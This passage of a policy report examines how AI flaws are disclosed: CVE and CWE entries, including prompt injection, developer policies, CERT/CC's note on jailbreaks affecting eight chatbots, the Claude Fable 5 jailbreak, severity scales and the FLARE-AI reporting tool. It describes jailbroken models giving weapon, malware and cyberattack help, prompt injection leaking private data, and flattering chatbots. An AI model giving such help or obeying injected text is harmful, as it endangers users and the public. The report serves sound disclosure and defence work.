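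CNAs had been rejecting many flaws in models themselves, so few could appear in the list, and these figures don't show that such flaws are rare. The counts also depend on how accurately Maugeri's agents interpreted records that are often only a sentence or two long. Maugeri recommends that future work also draw on full advisories.

New CNAs may increase the total without changing this pattern. In April 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, announced that its CSAI Foundation had become a CNA for AI infrastructure. *CSAI Is Now Issuing CVEs for MCP Servers* (Dumbris, 2026) describes it as the first CNA with that scope. The foundation covers MCP servers, which connect AI models to outside tools and data. These servers are part of the surrounding software, where NVIDIA and the working group expect to find most vulnerabilities.

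### Developers' policies on hosted services and jailbreaks

In June 2024, Microsoft adopted a practice of publishing CVE records for flaws in its cloud services even when customers don't need to do anything. It assigned EchoLeak a CVE identifier under this practice. Google later announced a similar practice, according to CVE Board minutes from December 2024.

OpenAI, by contrast, generally assigns CVE identifiers to vulnerabilities in software it distributes, such as programs that customers install, but not to "server-side issues". Its November 2025 policy also requires a flaw to be exploitable and important, and excludes misconfigurations. The policy does not cover jailbreaks, hallucinations or other problems with a model's behavior, which OpenAI asks people to report through separate channels. A flaw like EchoLeak in a comparable OpenAI service would probably not have received an identifier.

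The practical justification for OpenAI's policy is that security teams already have more CVE records than they can handle, and they have no update to install when OpenAI has already repaired a fault. But CVE's rules also recommend assigning an identifier when people outside the company need to assess their own risk. For example, a hospital whose staff had pasted patient notes into a chatbot that leaked data would need to find out whose notes had leaked, even if OpenAI had already repaired the fault.

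The policy doesn't clearly break the rules, since "generally" leaves room for exceptions and many of the rules are recommendations. Once a flaw is public, a Root can have another CNA assign it a CVE identifier, even if OpenAI has announced in advance that it won't. A researcher could try this with a server-side flaw in ChatGPT. This process doesn't apply to flaws that only OpenAI knows about, and the policy covers only vulnerabilities found outside OpenAI's standard internal security work.

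Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) also separates ordinary security from model behavior. It covers technical vulnerabilities in Anthropic's websites and applications, but excludes adversarial testing of its models and problems with the content of their answers. People can send jailbreaks to a separate email address. The policy does not mention CVE numbers, but it dates from February 2025, well before Anthropic became a CNA. Anthropic's CNA scope includes its services, so it can assign CVE numbers to flaws on its servers, as Microsoft does.

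Smaller companies' policies are often vague. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' disclosure policies, describes 29 vendors that handle AI flaws under their existing security rules. Twenty-one list the AI products they accept reports about, 12 list types of AI vulnerability, and only two offer guidance written for AI. Eight don't clearly distinguish AI flaws from ordinary security bugs, so researchers have to guess what those companies will accept.

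### How much of frontier AI is missing

The most advanced models mostly run as hosted services, so these policies leave a large part of frontier AI outside the public record. Tools that customers install are covered best. For example, the three Claude-related vulnerabilities at the top of Expel's list are all in Claude Code. Coverage of the servers depends on the company, and model behavior is almost entirely absent unless it leads to a conventional security failure.

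CVE's rules also advise against assigning identifiers to flaws in products that were never publicly available. This excludes models that a developer uses only internally, even if its own staff and systems depend on them.

Nobody can reliably estimate what percentage of flaws lack a CVE record, because only the developers know how many they have fixed on their own servers. A company's AI products may have few CVE records because they are secure, because few people have tested them, or because the company rarely assigns CVE identifiers. An agency that compared Microsoft with OpenAI by counting CVE records would penalize Microsoft for disclosing more.

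### MITRE's list of AI weaknesses

MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) can list a type of mistake even if no product with that mistake has a CVE number. CWE is therefore well suited to describing flaws in AI systems while people argue about individual cases. CWE and CVE participants set up an AI working group to find and fill gaps in the list, according to CWE's *Working Groups (WGs) and Special Interest Groups (SIGs)*.

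The first AI entries came in CWE version 4.15, in July 2024. CWE-1426 covers failing to check a generative AI system's output before using it. MITRE also revised CWE-1039, which covers recognition systems that handle deliberately altered inputs poorly, such as a stop sign changed slightly so that a car's software reads it as a speed limit sign. NVIDIA uses the same example to argue that the model is not at fault. CWE-1039 avoids that dispute by referring to a recognition "mechanism", which can include the software around the model.

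MITRE also added AI examples to much older entries, including the one for SQL injection. An AI product can have the same bugs as any other website, and its developers don't need a new category for them.

Prompt injection has its own entry, CWE-1427, titled "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". Two contributors proposed text on prompt injection in 2023, and Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted an entry in June 2024, according to CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*. The working group gave feedback that September, and MITRE published the entry in version 4.16.

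The entry describes a product that uses outside text to build a prompt for a language model. The way the product builds the prompt causes the model to fail to distinguish that text from the developer's instructions, so an attacker who controls the text can direct the model.

GCVE's *CWE-1427* links the entry to CVE-2024-3303, a vulnerability in GitLab, a service where programmers store code and discuss problems in posts called issues. An attacker could use prompt injection to obtain the contents of a private issue. GitLab published the record in February 2025 and listed 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2 as fixed versions. GitLab's customers can use the CVE number to find which update they need, and programmers elsewhere can look up the CWE number to learn what kind of mistake to look for.

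CWE-1427 places the mistake in how the product constructs the prompt, as NVIDIA would. But the product's developers can't fully correct it if the model can't reliably tell instructions from data. GitLab, for example, could close one route to its private issues without making the model better at recognizing other malicious text.

MITRE plans to describe such problems more precisely in CWE 5.0. CWE's *News & Events* (2026) announced on 3 September that the changes include development stages specific to AI. At present, CWE entries use the stages of ordinary software development to record when a mistake enters a product, and those stages have no obvious place for something like training a model. The new stages will also apply to advice on detecting and preventing a weakness.

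MITRE will be able to label each entry with the aspects of a weakness it concerns, such as a behavior, a resource or a type of technology. It will also be able to mark two entries as overlapping. This could help with prompt injection, which resembles older kinds of command injection but has a different cause. Another change replaces the term "category" with "grouping" because people kept confusing categories with classes, another term in the list.

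Some of these changes would break software that reads the current list, so MITRE plans to release version 4.21 in the old format alongside 5.0. Security tools that keep using the old format will generally receive the new information as written notes, which programs can't easily sort or search.

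## How model flaws reach other companies and government today

Programmers can look up prompt injection in MITRE's list of weaknesses, but Google's staff wouldn't learn from it that a new jailbreak of Anthropic's model also works on Google's. Jailbreaks also seldom get CVE identifiers, so people have to share warnings about them in other ways. A coordinator can publish a notice naming every affected company. Government testers can report privately to the company whose model they tested. Companies can also warn one another in confidence, as members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, have agreed to do.

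### Why one jailbreak can work on several models

A jailbreak is usually ordinary text, so someone who has used it on one chatbot can paste it unchanged into another. It may well work there too, because developers train their models on much of the same public writing and then teach them to refuse in similar ways. If several companies' training misses the same kind of disguised request, it can fool all their models.

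Many services add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block anything that looks dangerous. One company's classifier may stop a jailbreak that works on its model, while another's lets it through. Whether a jailbreak succeeds therefore depends on the whole product as well as the model.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Apostol Vassilev of NIST proved in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can resist every hostile prompt. The proof implies that every model will have some jailbreaks, but not that different models will share them.

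The evidence that model flaws often reach other companies consists mostly of individual cases. CERT/CC, the coordination center at Carnegie Mellon, has published a note on two jailbreaks that each worked on at least seven companies' chatbots with almost identical wording. A guest on a September 2026 podcast, CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, described jailbreaks that worked on small downloadable models and then on frontier systems. Such transfer is worrying because an attacker can practice on a downloaded model without any company seeing the attempts.

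However, safeguards differ between models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, report that research by one of them, using simple, public techniques, found tens to hundreds of "universal" jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. A universal jailbreak works for many kinds of harmful request, but not necessarily on every company's model. The other two models apparently held up better against the same techniques.

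None of these sources measures how often a jailbreak of one company's model works on another's. To find out, researchers could try a large set of jailbreaks from one model, unchanged, on the current versions of the others. The figure would soon go out of date, since companies keep changing their safeguards. A developer that hears about a rival's jailbreak therefore has to test it on its own model, which is easy with the exact prompt and much harder with only a general description.

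### CERT/CC's note on eight chatbots

In January 2025, CERT/CC published a note about a jailbreak of ChatGPT. In April it published a broader one, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), numbered VU#667211. David Kuzsmar reported one of the jailbreaks and Jacob Liddle reported the other. Both let users get instructions on subjects such as illegal drugs, weapons, phishing emails and malware.

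Kuzsmar's jailbreak worked on ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's chatbot. Liddle's worked on all of these except Meta AI. CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own" but thought they were more dangerous because they affected so many services.

CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March, 50 days before it published the note on 25 April. Meta had 38 days' notice. X, which CERT/CC listed as the supplier of Grok, had 17 days, well short of the usual 45 to 90. Microsoft does not appear in the list of notifications, although its Copilot is among the affected services.

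CERT/CC published a reply only from DeepSeek and recorded that it had received no statement from the other six companies on the list. DeepSeek answered on 27 March that this was a traditional jailbreak, not a vulnerability in the system's architecture. It also said that the model had made up the supposedly internal information in the reporter's example, and promised to keep improving its protections.

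This makes it hard to tell what anyone fixed. CERT/CC wrote that "various affected vendors" had provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak, but the published note contains only DeepSeek's statement and doesn't name any company that made a change. Other vendors may have made changes without replying. The note also doesn't give model versions, so a customer reading it later couldn't tell whether her chatbot still had the problem.

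The versions of the note meant for software are even less useful. CERT/CC's data record contains no CVE identifier or severity score. A separate machine-readable advisory gives a status only for DeepSeek, which it marks as "known not affected" by the first jailbreak, even though its text lists the company as affected. A program that read only the status field would therefore report DeepSeek as safe and identify no vulnerable companies.

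Still, the note lets anyone see which companies CERT/CC contacted, how long each had to respond and which had a statement published. A private report would not make this public. The number VU#667211 also lets people refer to the shared problem without a CVE identifier.

A more recent complaint suggests that involving CERT/CC doesn't guarantee a reply. In iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a researcher says that several jailbreaks he described in July together with CERT staff still work on Anthropic's chatbots, and that the company has not answered his emails. This is one person's account on a Greek technology site, so it is weak evidence of how Anthropic usually handles reports.

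### The precedent from 2020

Five years earlier, in March 2020, CERT/CC had published a note on an even broader AI flaw. It affects classifiers trained by gradient descent, a method that repeatedly adjusts a model's numbers to reduce its errors. Almost all neural networks learn this way. An attacker who can influence the input to such a classifier can change it very slightly and make the classifier assign a label the attacker has chosen.

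The consequences depend on what the classifier is used for. CERT/CC's examples include speech recognition that transcribes words nobody said, facial recognition that identifies the wrong person, and a Tesla that wrongly changed lanes in a closed-course demonstration.

CERT/CC did not notify any suppliers because the flaw was in the training method, not in a particular product. It also noted that companies tend not to disclose which learning algorithms they use, so even a customer who understood the warning might not know whether it applied. CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended training and testing models on hostile inputs, which makes attacks harder but doesn't rule them out, and protecting the model with other safeguards.

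The earlier note was a reasonable way to warn everyone about a weakness that no one could patch, but it left nobody in particular responsible for acting. The 2025 note improved on this by naming companies and recording when they were told, because it described behavior that individual developers could at least reduce.

Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the AI security response team at the institute that houses CERT/CC, said in July 2026 that people often report an AI flaw to only one supplier. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, she explained that the finder may have noticed the flaw in one product and has no reason to check all the others. She wants CERT/CC to check them and then issue CVE identifiers and vulnerability notes. For jailbreaks, the 2025 case suggests that notes will be more dependable than CVE identifiers.

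Many people who find flaws don't know that CERT/CC could help. Longpre and colleagues found that AI researchers were even less aware of coordinators such as CERT/CC than of developers' own reporting forms. Eight of the 12 reporting systems they compared coordinate between organizations to some extent, but recipients do not pass reports on by default.

### Government testers and OpenAI's agent

CAISI, the center at NIST that tests frontier models, reported flaws to a single company in 2025. In July, it had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that can browse websites and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI reported in September that CAISI had found two security vulnerabilities in the agent. Under some circumstances, they could have let an attacker take control of the computers the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged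 in.

OpenAI's engineers first thought other protections made the vulnerabilities useless. CAISI then demonstrated an attack that succeeded about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

That is much faster than the 50 days between CERT/CC's first notifications and its note, but the cases differ. OpenAI had a working demonstration of specific security bugs in a product it controlled, while companies that receive a jailbreak have to make a model refuse a kind of request without refusing too many harmless ones. CAISI's persistence probably also mattered, because a less expert finder might have given up when the engineers dismissed the bugs.

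OpenAI and Anthropic first agreed to government testing in August 2024, with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. The announcement provided for access to major new models before and after release, and for feedback to each company in collaboration with the institute's British counterpart. It did not provide for warnings to other developers. *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) describes the channels that many developers now have with the US government, including CAISI, as bilateral and voluntary. A bilateral channel can get a flaw fixed quickly in one product but leave it in a competitor's.

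CAISI could help with this in a way a company could not, because it tests models from several developers. It can try an attack found in one company's agent on another company's agent without telling the second company where the idea came from. The OpenAI case does not show whether CAISI did this.

The government's newer tests are also voluntary. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that called for a framework to assess whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finished the framework by its August deadline and that officials were then discussing next steps. The tests mainly measure what a model can do, so they may show that it is dangerous without finding a particular flaw to fix. Since developers can decline to take part, the framework can't by itself make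 one developer warn the others.

### The jailbreak that led to export controls

In June 2026, within days of the launch of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, US officials heard from other companies that researchers at Amazon and several other firms had jailbroken the model, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington research group. The jailbreak apparently let the researchers extract information useful for cyberattacks.

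Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and withdraw the model. On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including those in the United States, from using Fable 5. This was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict an AI model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

The severity of the jailbreak is still disputed. Anthropic called it potential and narrow, and found in its own tests that several weaker models, including some from other companies, could produce the same results. This is good evidence that the jailbreak gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. But those models may never have refused the request, so the tests don't show that the same jailbreak worked on them.

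Anthropic trained a better classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. CAISI independently checked this result, and Anthropic announced the model's return on 30 June. The check gave the public better evidence of a fix than CERT/CC's 2025 note did, although it covered only one technique. Anthropic also promised designated government partners earlier access to future models that significantly advance capabilities, according to Quartz (2026).

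A company that hears of this case might reasonably become more careful about what it tells officials. The government learned of a possible flaw in a competitor's product and imposed a severe restriction before anyone had agreed on how bad the flaw was. Officials could reply that they had to act quickly because people worldwide were already using the model.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

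Amazon and Anthropic also had a way to discuss the jailbreak privately. Both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by AI companies. Its other members in June 2026 were Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six have joined a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities that are specific to the most advanced models and agents. The agreement covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, and related risks to public safety.

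Meserole, who runs the Forum, told Congress that building on channels like this one would be quicker than creating new institutions. He has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it has some merit, because engineers may be more willing to send a rival a dangerous prompt if both companies have already agreed on who will see it.

The law makes companies cautious about sharing information. Exchanges between competitors can draw antitrust scrutiny, and export-control law may restrict what companies can send abroad. Meserole asked for clear guidance on both, and wanted the government to explain when it might have to make public the sensitive information that companies give it voluntarily.

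Outsiders can check who belongs to the Forum and what subjects the agreement covers, but not much else. Meserole's testimony doesn't describe any flaw that one member reported to another, or give the number of reports or the time members took to act on them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the agreement but want the public to know how much the companies use it. Totals would show this without revealing any jailbreaks.

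Without such figures, no one can tell whether the agreement works well. It could be preventing serious misuse every week, or the members could rarely send each other anything. The Fable 5 case doesn't show whether it does either, because Amazon may have used the Forum's channel, written to Anthropic directly, or gone first to the government.

The membership also leaves gaps. Of the eight chatbots in CERT/CC's note, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral's come from companies outside the Forum.

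### What a finder may tell the next company

Independent researchers can't use the Forum's channel, so they have to approach developers themselves, and many developers do not want jailbreak reports. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Another 44%, often companies that build applications on other firms' models, had policies that did not mention AI. Jailbreaks were among the problems companies seldom accepted, at 27%.

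Even when a company gives an address for reports, the sender may get only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper says this happened when he emailed xAI, the developer of Grok, in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak. His email included redacted evidence that the model had given clear guidance on building a chemical weapon. Google sends people who find jailbreaks to the feedback buttons in its products, where he and Gleave found no way to describe a method or track a report.

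OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreak reports through bug bounties, but participants in their programs on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons must sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's terms cover even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is unclear whether a participant may tell a second company that its model has the same flaw. If they are right, the jailbreaks that work on the most models could be the hardest to report to everyone affected.

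The usual reasons for withholding a flaw from the public until companies can respond don't apply to telling another developer in confidence. Anthropic seems to accept this for cyberattacks. After the Fable 5 episode, it opened an unpaid reporting program that doesn't require a non-disclosure agreement. Finders can report the same jailbreak to other affected companies, and can publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic.

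Barton-Cooper and Gleave have a stake in easier reporting, because both work for organizations whose researchers look for such flaws. But they quote the companies' own terms, and the lack of replies they complain about is similar to the rows of missing statements in CERT/CC's note.

### Scales for rating jailbreaks

The argument over Fable 5 was partly about how to describe a jailbreak's severity. In response, Anthropic proposed the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale so that developers and governments could discuss the risk in consistent terms. It drafted the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Project Glasswing partners, and based it on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores software bugs out of 10.

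The new scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, according to IT Brief New Zealand, and uses four measures.

| Measure | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak gives even experts much more help than existing tools |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It works on the first or second try, with little skill |
| Discoverability | The technique is already widely known or easy to find |

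Capability gain depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe bug in common logging software. SecurityBrief New Zealand explains that a jailbroken model that found the bug before its disclosure would have given an attacker a great advantage, but one that finds it now adds nothing because ordinary scanners can find it too. A rating therefore needs a date. It also needs to name the model, because the same prompt could be trivial on a weak chatbot and serious on a strong one. For that reason, CERT/CC could not have given its eight services a single CJS score.

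In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). The system is also modeled on CVSS and grades jailbreaks by the capabilities they unlock, their scope and how easily people can use them. These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's, which is unsurprising because Anthropic and the three partners it named are all members of the Forum.

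OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, is developing a broader system called AIVSS that also covers problems such as data poisoning and misaligned agents. Resilient Cyber's author, a founding member of that project, would rather have jailbreak ratings in AIVSS than controlled by the companies whose models are being rated. His concern is sound, although his role in the project gives him a reason to raise it. A developer that scores jailbreaks of its own models has the same temptation to understate their severity as Flock has when it scores bugs in its own cameras.

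He also objects that the four measures leave out what the jailbroken system can do. The same factor makes ATLAS techniques hard to score. CVSS scores ignore each system's circumstances too, which is one reason CISA has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on them.

A shared scale would still have been useful in June. With one, Anthropic and the Commerce Department could have disagreed about a particular measure, such as whether weaker models offered the same help, and someone could have tested it. But the CJS scale covers only cyberattacks, and a score doesn't determine who must receive the report or how long a company has to fix the problem.

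### Speed, reach and public record

| Route | Speed | Reach | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC's note, 2025 | Published 17 to 50 days after notifying companies | Anyone who reads it; eight services named | Dates and one reply, but no company-by-company account of fixes |
| CAISI's report on OpenAI's agent, 2025 | Fixed within one business day | OpenAI and the government | OpenAI's summary in September |
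| Reports to officials about Fable 5, 2026 | Reached officials within days; model's return announced 18 days after the restrictions | Anthropic, the government and the firms that found it | News coverage, Anthropic's account and CAISI's check of the fix |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | No times in Meserole's testimony | Six member companies | Members and subjects, but no cases in the testimony |

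The speeds are not directly comparable, because CERT/CC's figure measures time to publication and CAISI's measures time to a fix. Some of the companies CERT/CC contacted may have changed their chatbots within a day of hearing from it.

When several companies share a flaw, it matters more how many of them a report reaches. CAISI's report protected OpenAI's users but, as far as the public account shows, nobody else's. The Forum's agreement could protect users of six companies' models at once. If its members use it, it would be the best existing route for reporting a jailbreak that gave real help with a biological weapon. CERT/CC can contact any company in confidence, including those outside the Forum.

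CERT/CC's approach also produces the best public record, despite the contradictions in its 2025 note. That record would be more useful if CERT/CC retested the chatbots before publication and recorded the result and date for each one. Readers would then not have to rely on companies to send statements.

CERT/CC's wider reach may be harder to use for serious flaws. In 2025, with CISA's sponsorship, it sent the same warning to OpenAI and to the Chinese company DeepSeek, and could publish only DeepSeek's answer. American officials might object to sending a Chinese developer the details of a jailbreak that unlocked advanced hacking abilities, even if the same flaw put the developer's users at risk.

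## Proposed reporting systems for AI flaws

Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on eight companies' chatbots has to work out whom to tell. Since 2024, researchers have designed systems to make this easier and to record flaws that CVE leaves out, such as bias. Governments have also proposed reporting measures, though most cover attacks, software bugs or harm that has already happened.

### A catalogue modelled on CVE

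Cattell and colleagues call their design Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. A confirmed flaw would get an entry in their proposed catalogue, Common Flaws and Exposures, much as a vulnerability gets a CVE record. The main difference is that CVE applies one definition of a vulnerability to every product, whereas this system would judge each model against its own *model card*, the document in which a developer describes it. The card would have to state what the model is for and how well it should perform. It would also list known problems that the developer can't or won't fix in the next year.

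The same behavior could therefore be a flaw in one system but not in another. A developer might disclose in the card for a bare language model that the model can produce hate speech. If the developer then adds a filter and states that the complete system blocks hate speech, a reliable way to make the system produce it becomes reportable.

The finder submits her inputs, the outputs the model should not have given, and an argument that they contradict the model card. The developer checks whether the samples support her claim, then whether the card covers the behavior. It can reject the report on either ground, or because the evidence is incomplete or biased. If it accepts the report, software stores the samples and reruns them periodically, because the flaw may return in a later version of the model.

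The finder can appeal a rejection to a panel of independent experts. Cattell and colleagues don't want developers to have the final word, especially when nobody else can verify the flaw. The panel could settle the dispute by reviewing the developer's confidential data without making it public. The developer would have to cooperate, though, because no law obliges a company to hand over that data.

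A developer could also keep a model's problems from counting as flaws by promising very little in its model card. Cattell and colleagues consider the card for one of Mistral's early models too sparse for their process. They propose a "common use" clause, which would bring a popular use of a model into scope even if the card doesn't mention it. Applying the clause would require measuring how popular each use is, and for a hosted model only the developer has the usage records.

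### Why one bad output is not enough

Cattell and colleagues give a sample card for a malware detector with a false negative rate of 0.1, meaning it misses 10% of malicious files. Suppose a customer tests it on 20 malicious files and it misses one. A detector working exactly as described would have a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, chance of missing at least one of the 20. Although the missed file could do real damage, it is not evidence that the card is wrong.

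Now suppose she tests 200 files. The detector should miss about 20, and anything from 12 to 28 would be unremarkable. If it misses 40, the probability of a result that bad by chance is less than one in 10,000, so she has a strong case.

Her case also depends on how she chose the files. If she had tested 2,000 files and sent the developer 150 of the misses and 50 successes, her report would show a 75% miss rate for a detector that was working normally. The panel could ask the developer for a fairer sample. That protects developers from misleading reports and finders from a developer that dismisses good evidence with statistics nobody can check.

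Some failures are serious enough that even one is unacceptable. If a developer promises in an image generator's model card that its pictures are safe for children, a single obscene picture might be enough to establish a flaw. Chatbots are harder to judge because their model cards may include only a claim that the model refuses dangerous requests, without a refusal rate to test.

### The trial at DEF CON

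The design had a large public trial in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) report in *To Err is AI* that 495 participants produced 200 flaw reports about OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The organizers had deliberately filled OLMo's model card with claims the model could not meet. They paid $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

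Reviewers sent most of the reports back at the first check. The most common reason was that the participant had shown one example of a known kind of failure without showing that it was systematic. This frustrated a security engineer who kept submitting single jailbreaks. The reviewers then offered $50 for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 for evidence of a general failure. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks for $50 each, so at the end of the first day the reviewers excluded jailbreaks from the smaller prize. The engineer learned to demonstrate general failures and earned $2,350.

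Another participant, a policy researcher, noticed that the card could be read as supporting the use of OLMo for legal advice, and showed the model giving such advice, some of it wrong or invented. The developers then changed the card to rule out this use. The change was easy to make and helps careful users, but it doesn't help people who never read the card.

Through the reports, the reviewers also discovered that they had connected OLMo's safety filter more permissively than they expected, which made jailbreaks easier.

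The trial suggests that people can learn to meet the higher standard of evidence, but teaching them took a lot of work. McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small peer review, and they doubt the event would have succeeded without face-to-face help. In spot checks, reviewers found that some participants' arguments didn't match their own data, which they could tell because the system had logged every prompt and answer.

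The trial was a weaker test of the independent panel because the people judging the reports came from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes. Volunteers helped participants argue their cases. The Allen Institute is also unusually open about its models, and a company that keeps its model secret and has a reputation to protect might be less willing to concede a flaw.

### Standard reports, legal protection and a coordination center

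A better way of judging reports helps little if researchers are afraid to send them. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) makes three proposals to get more reports written and delivered. Stanford HAI summarizes the proposals in *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025).

They want a standard report form and rules of conduct that tell researchers to avoid harming users, protect people's privacy and report responsibly. The form would help developers reproduce flaws and prioritize them. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) adds that companies should pay bounties for flaws.

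They also want companies to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or ban their accounts. Many companies' terms restrict outside testing of their models. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, had long sought similar protection for people who study social media platforms and supports extending it to AI. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the protections security researchers already have may not cover jailbreaks, which companies often exclude from their security programs. Companies would still need to distinguish researchers from criminals who claim to be researchers after getting caught, and the rules of conduct would help them do so.

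The most ambitious proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center for flaws that several models share. It would pass each report to all the affected developers and keep a public record of known flaws and what developers did about them. Longpre says people now either email the developer about a flaw and hear nothing more, or post it on social media to shame the company, and neither ensures a fix.

CERT/CC already does part of this job, as its note on eight chatbots shows. The center would add a standard form and a continuous record of fixes, which that note lacked. In April 2025, the team was discussing a pilot with possible partners and planning a website for reports.

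### Twelve ways to report a flaw

The website became FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that Longpre and colleagues developed with input from MITRE, CERT/CC, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. They began by comparing 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Only three allow anonymous reports, and nine offer a way to make the problem public. Eight have some process for sharing reports with other organizations, but the researchers found little evidence that developers share them with competitors.

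The forms vary from seven fields to 53. The table shows five of them alongside FLARE-AI.

| Form | Fields in total | Required fields | Anonymous reports | Shares with other organizations | Route to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security form on Bugcrowd | 7 | 4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | 19 | 7 | Yes | No | Yes |
| CERT/CC | 23–29 | 13 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CISA | 28–45 | 18–20 | No | Yes | No |
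| MITRE ATLAS | 53 | 15 | No | Yes | No |
| FLARE-AI | 17–30 | 6 | Yes | Yes | No |

MITRE's form is the longest of the 12. A company's security team might be willing to complete it, but a member of the public who has noticed something odd in a chatbot probably wouldn't. Despite its length, it covers fewer types of information than FLARE-AI. By the researchers' count, MITRE's form covers 19 types with 53 fields, while FLARE-AI covers 22 with at most 30. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the finder has published the flaw or soon will, although the people who receive reports said they need to know this to set priorities.

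Between June and August 2025, the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including 14 academics, nine people who worked for AI developers, two from CERT/CC, and one each from MITRE and CISA. People who find flaws wanted a short form, while people who receive reports wanted more detail. The team compromised on a form that requires very little information and shows further questions only when earlier answers make them relevant.

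Academics pointed out that a chatbot that flatters its users may do little harm to any one person but a lot across millions, so the form now asks separately about harm to individuals and to society. Most of the organizations were North American or European, and finders elsewhere may have other needs.

### One report through FLARE-AI

Suppose a researcher discovers that the nurse trick works on the pharmacy's chatbot and on two other companies' chatbots.

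She first answers three yes-or-no questions in FLARE-AI: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. She knows of no harm, and she answers yes to the second question and no to the third. If she had answered yes to the third, the tool would have stopped the report and directed her to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. Of the 12 existing systems, only the AI Incident Database gives guidance on this.

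She then selects the affected products and can leave her contact details. The pharmacy doesn't reveal which version of the model it uses, so she chooses "unknown". The tool shows her the usage policies for the selected products to help her identify which rule the answers might break. She describes the flaw, rates its severity, explains how to reproduce it and attaches screenshots. She can also say when she intends to publish.

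At the end, she downloads the report in a format that other organizations' software can read. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on her answers, such as the three developers, CERT/CC and an incident database. She chooses which of them should get the report, and the tool sends it by email or directly to their systems, so she fills in one form instead of a separate one for each recipient.

Once a report is sent, the reporter depends on the recipients to act. FLARE-AI can't make a developer reply, and it doesn't keep a public list of who has fixed the flaw. Each report has its own identifier, so a second person who reported the same flaw would create a second identifier for it. CVE was created to prevent that confusion, and FLARE-AI would need a shared catalogue to do the same.

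The tool could also spread bad reports more widely, because someone could send an invented report to a dozen organizations as easily as an honest one. The fake SQLite vulnerabilities showed how much work invented reports create. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that people could abuse the sending system if it lacks proper controls.

Security researchers tried early versions of FLARE-AI by reporting real flaws they had already found, and the team then clarified confusing terms and added missing options. These sessions tested whether people could use the form. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the questions of whether the form leads to more reports, helps developers sort them faster or improves coordination between companies. Several organizations have committed to receiving reports through it, but its effect on fixes is still unknown.

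### American bills and the sharing center

In the United States, two bills from 2024 would have brought AI flaws into existing vulnerability databases. The Secure Artificial Intelligence Act, from Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis, would have required NIST and CISA to update the National Vulnerability Database and the CVE program to cover security vulnerabilities in AI. It would also have created a public database of voluntarily reported AI incidents. A House bill, the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, focused on the National Vulnerability Database. Both expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

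CVE probably lost little, because the CVE Program's 2024 rules already accepted vulnerabilities in AI products, and a bill about security vulnerabilities would not have added most cases of bias or bad advice. The incident database would have been a bigger change.

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instead called for the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the White House's cyber office to set up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC, to share information about AI security threats, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Many industries already have such centers, through which companies warn each other about attacks. In January 2025, CISA (2025) had also published a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about AI security.

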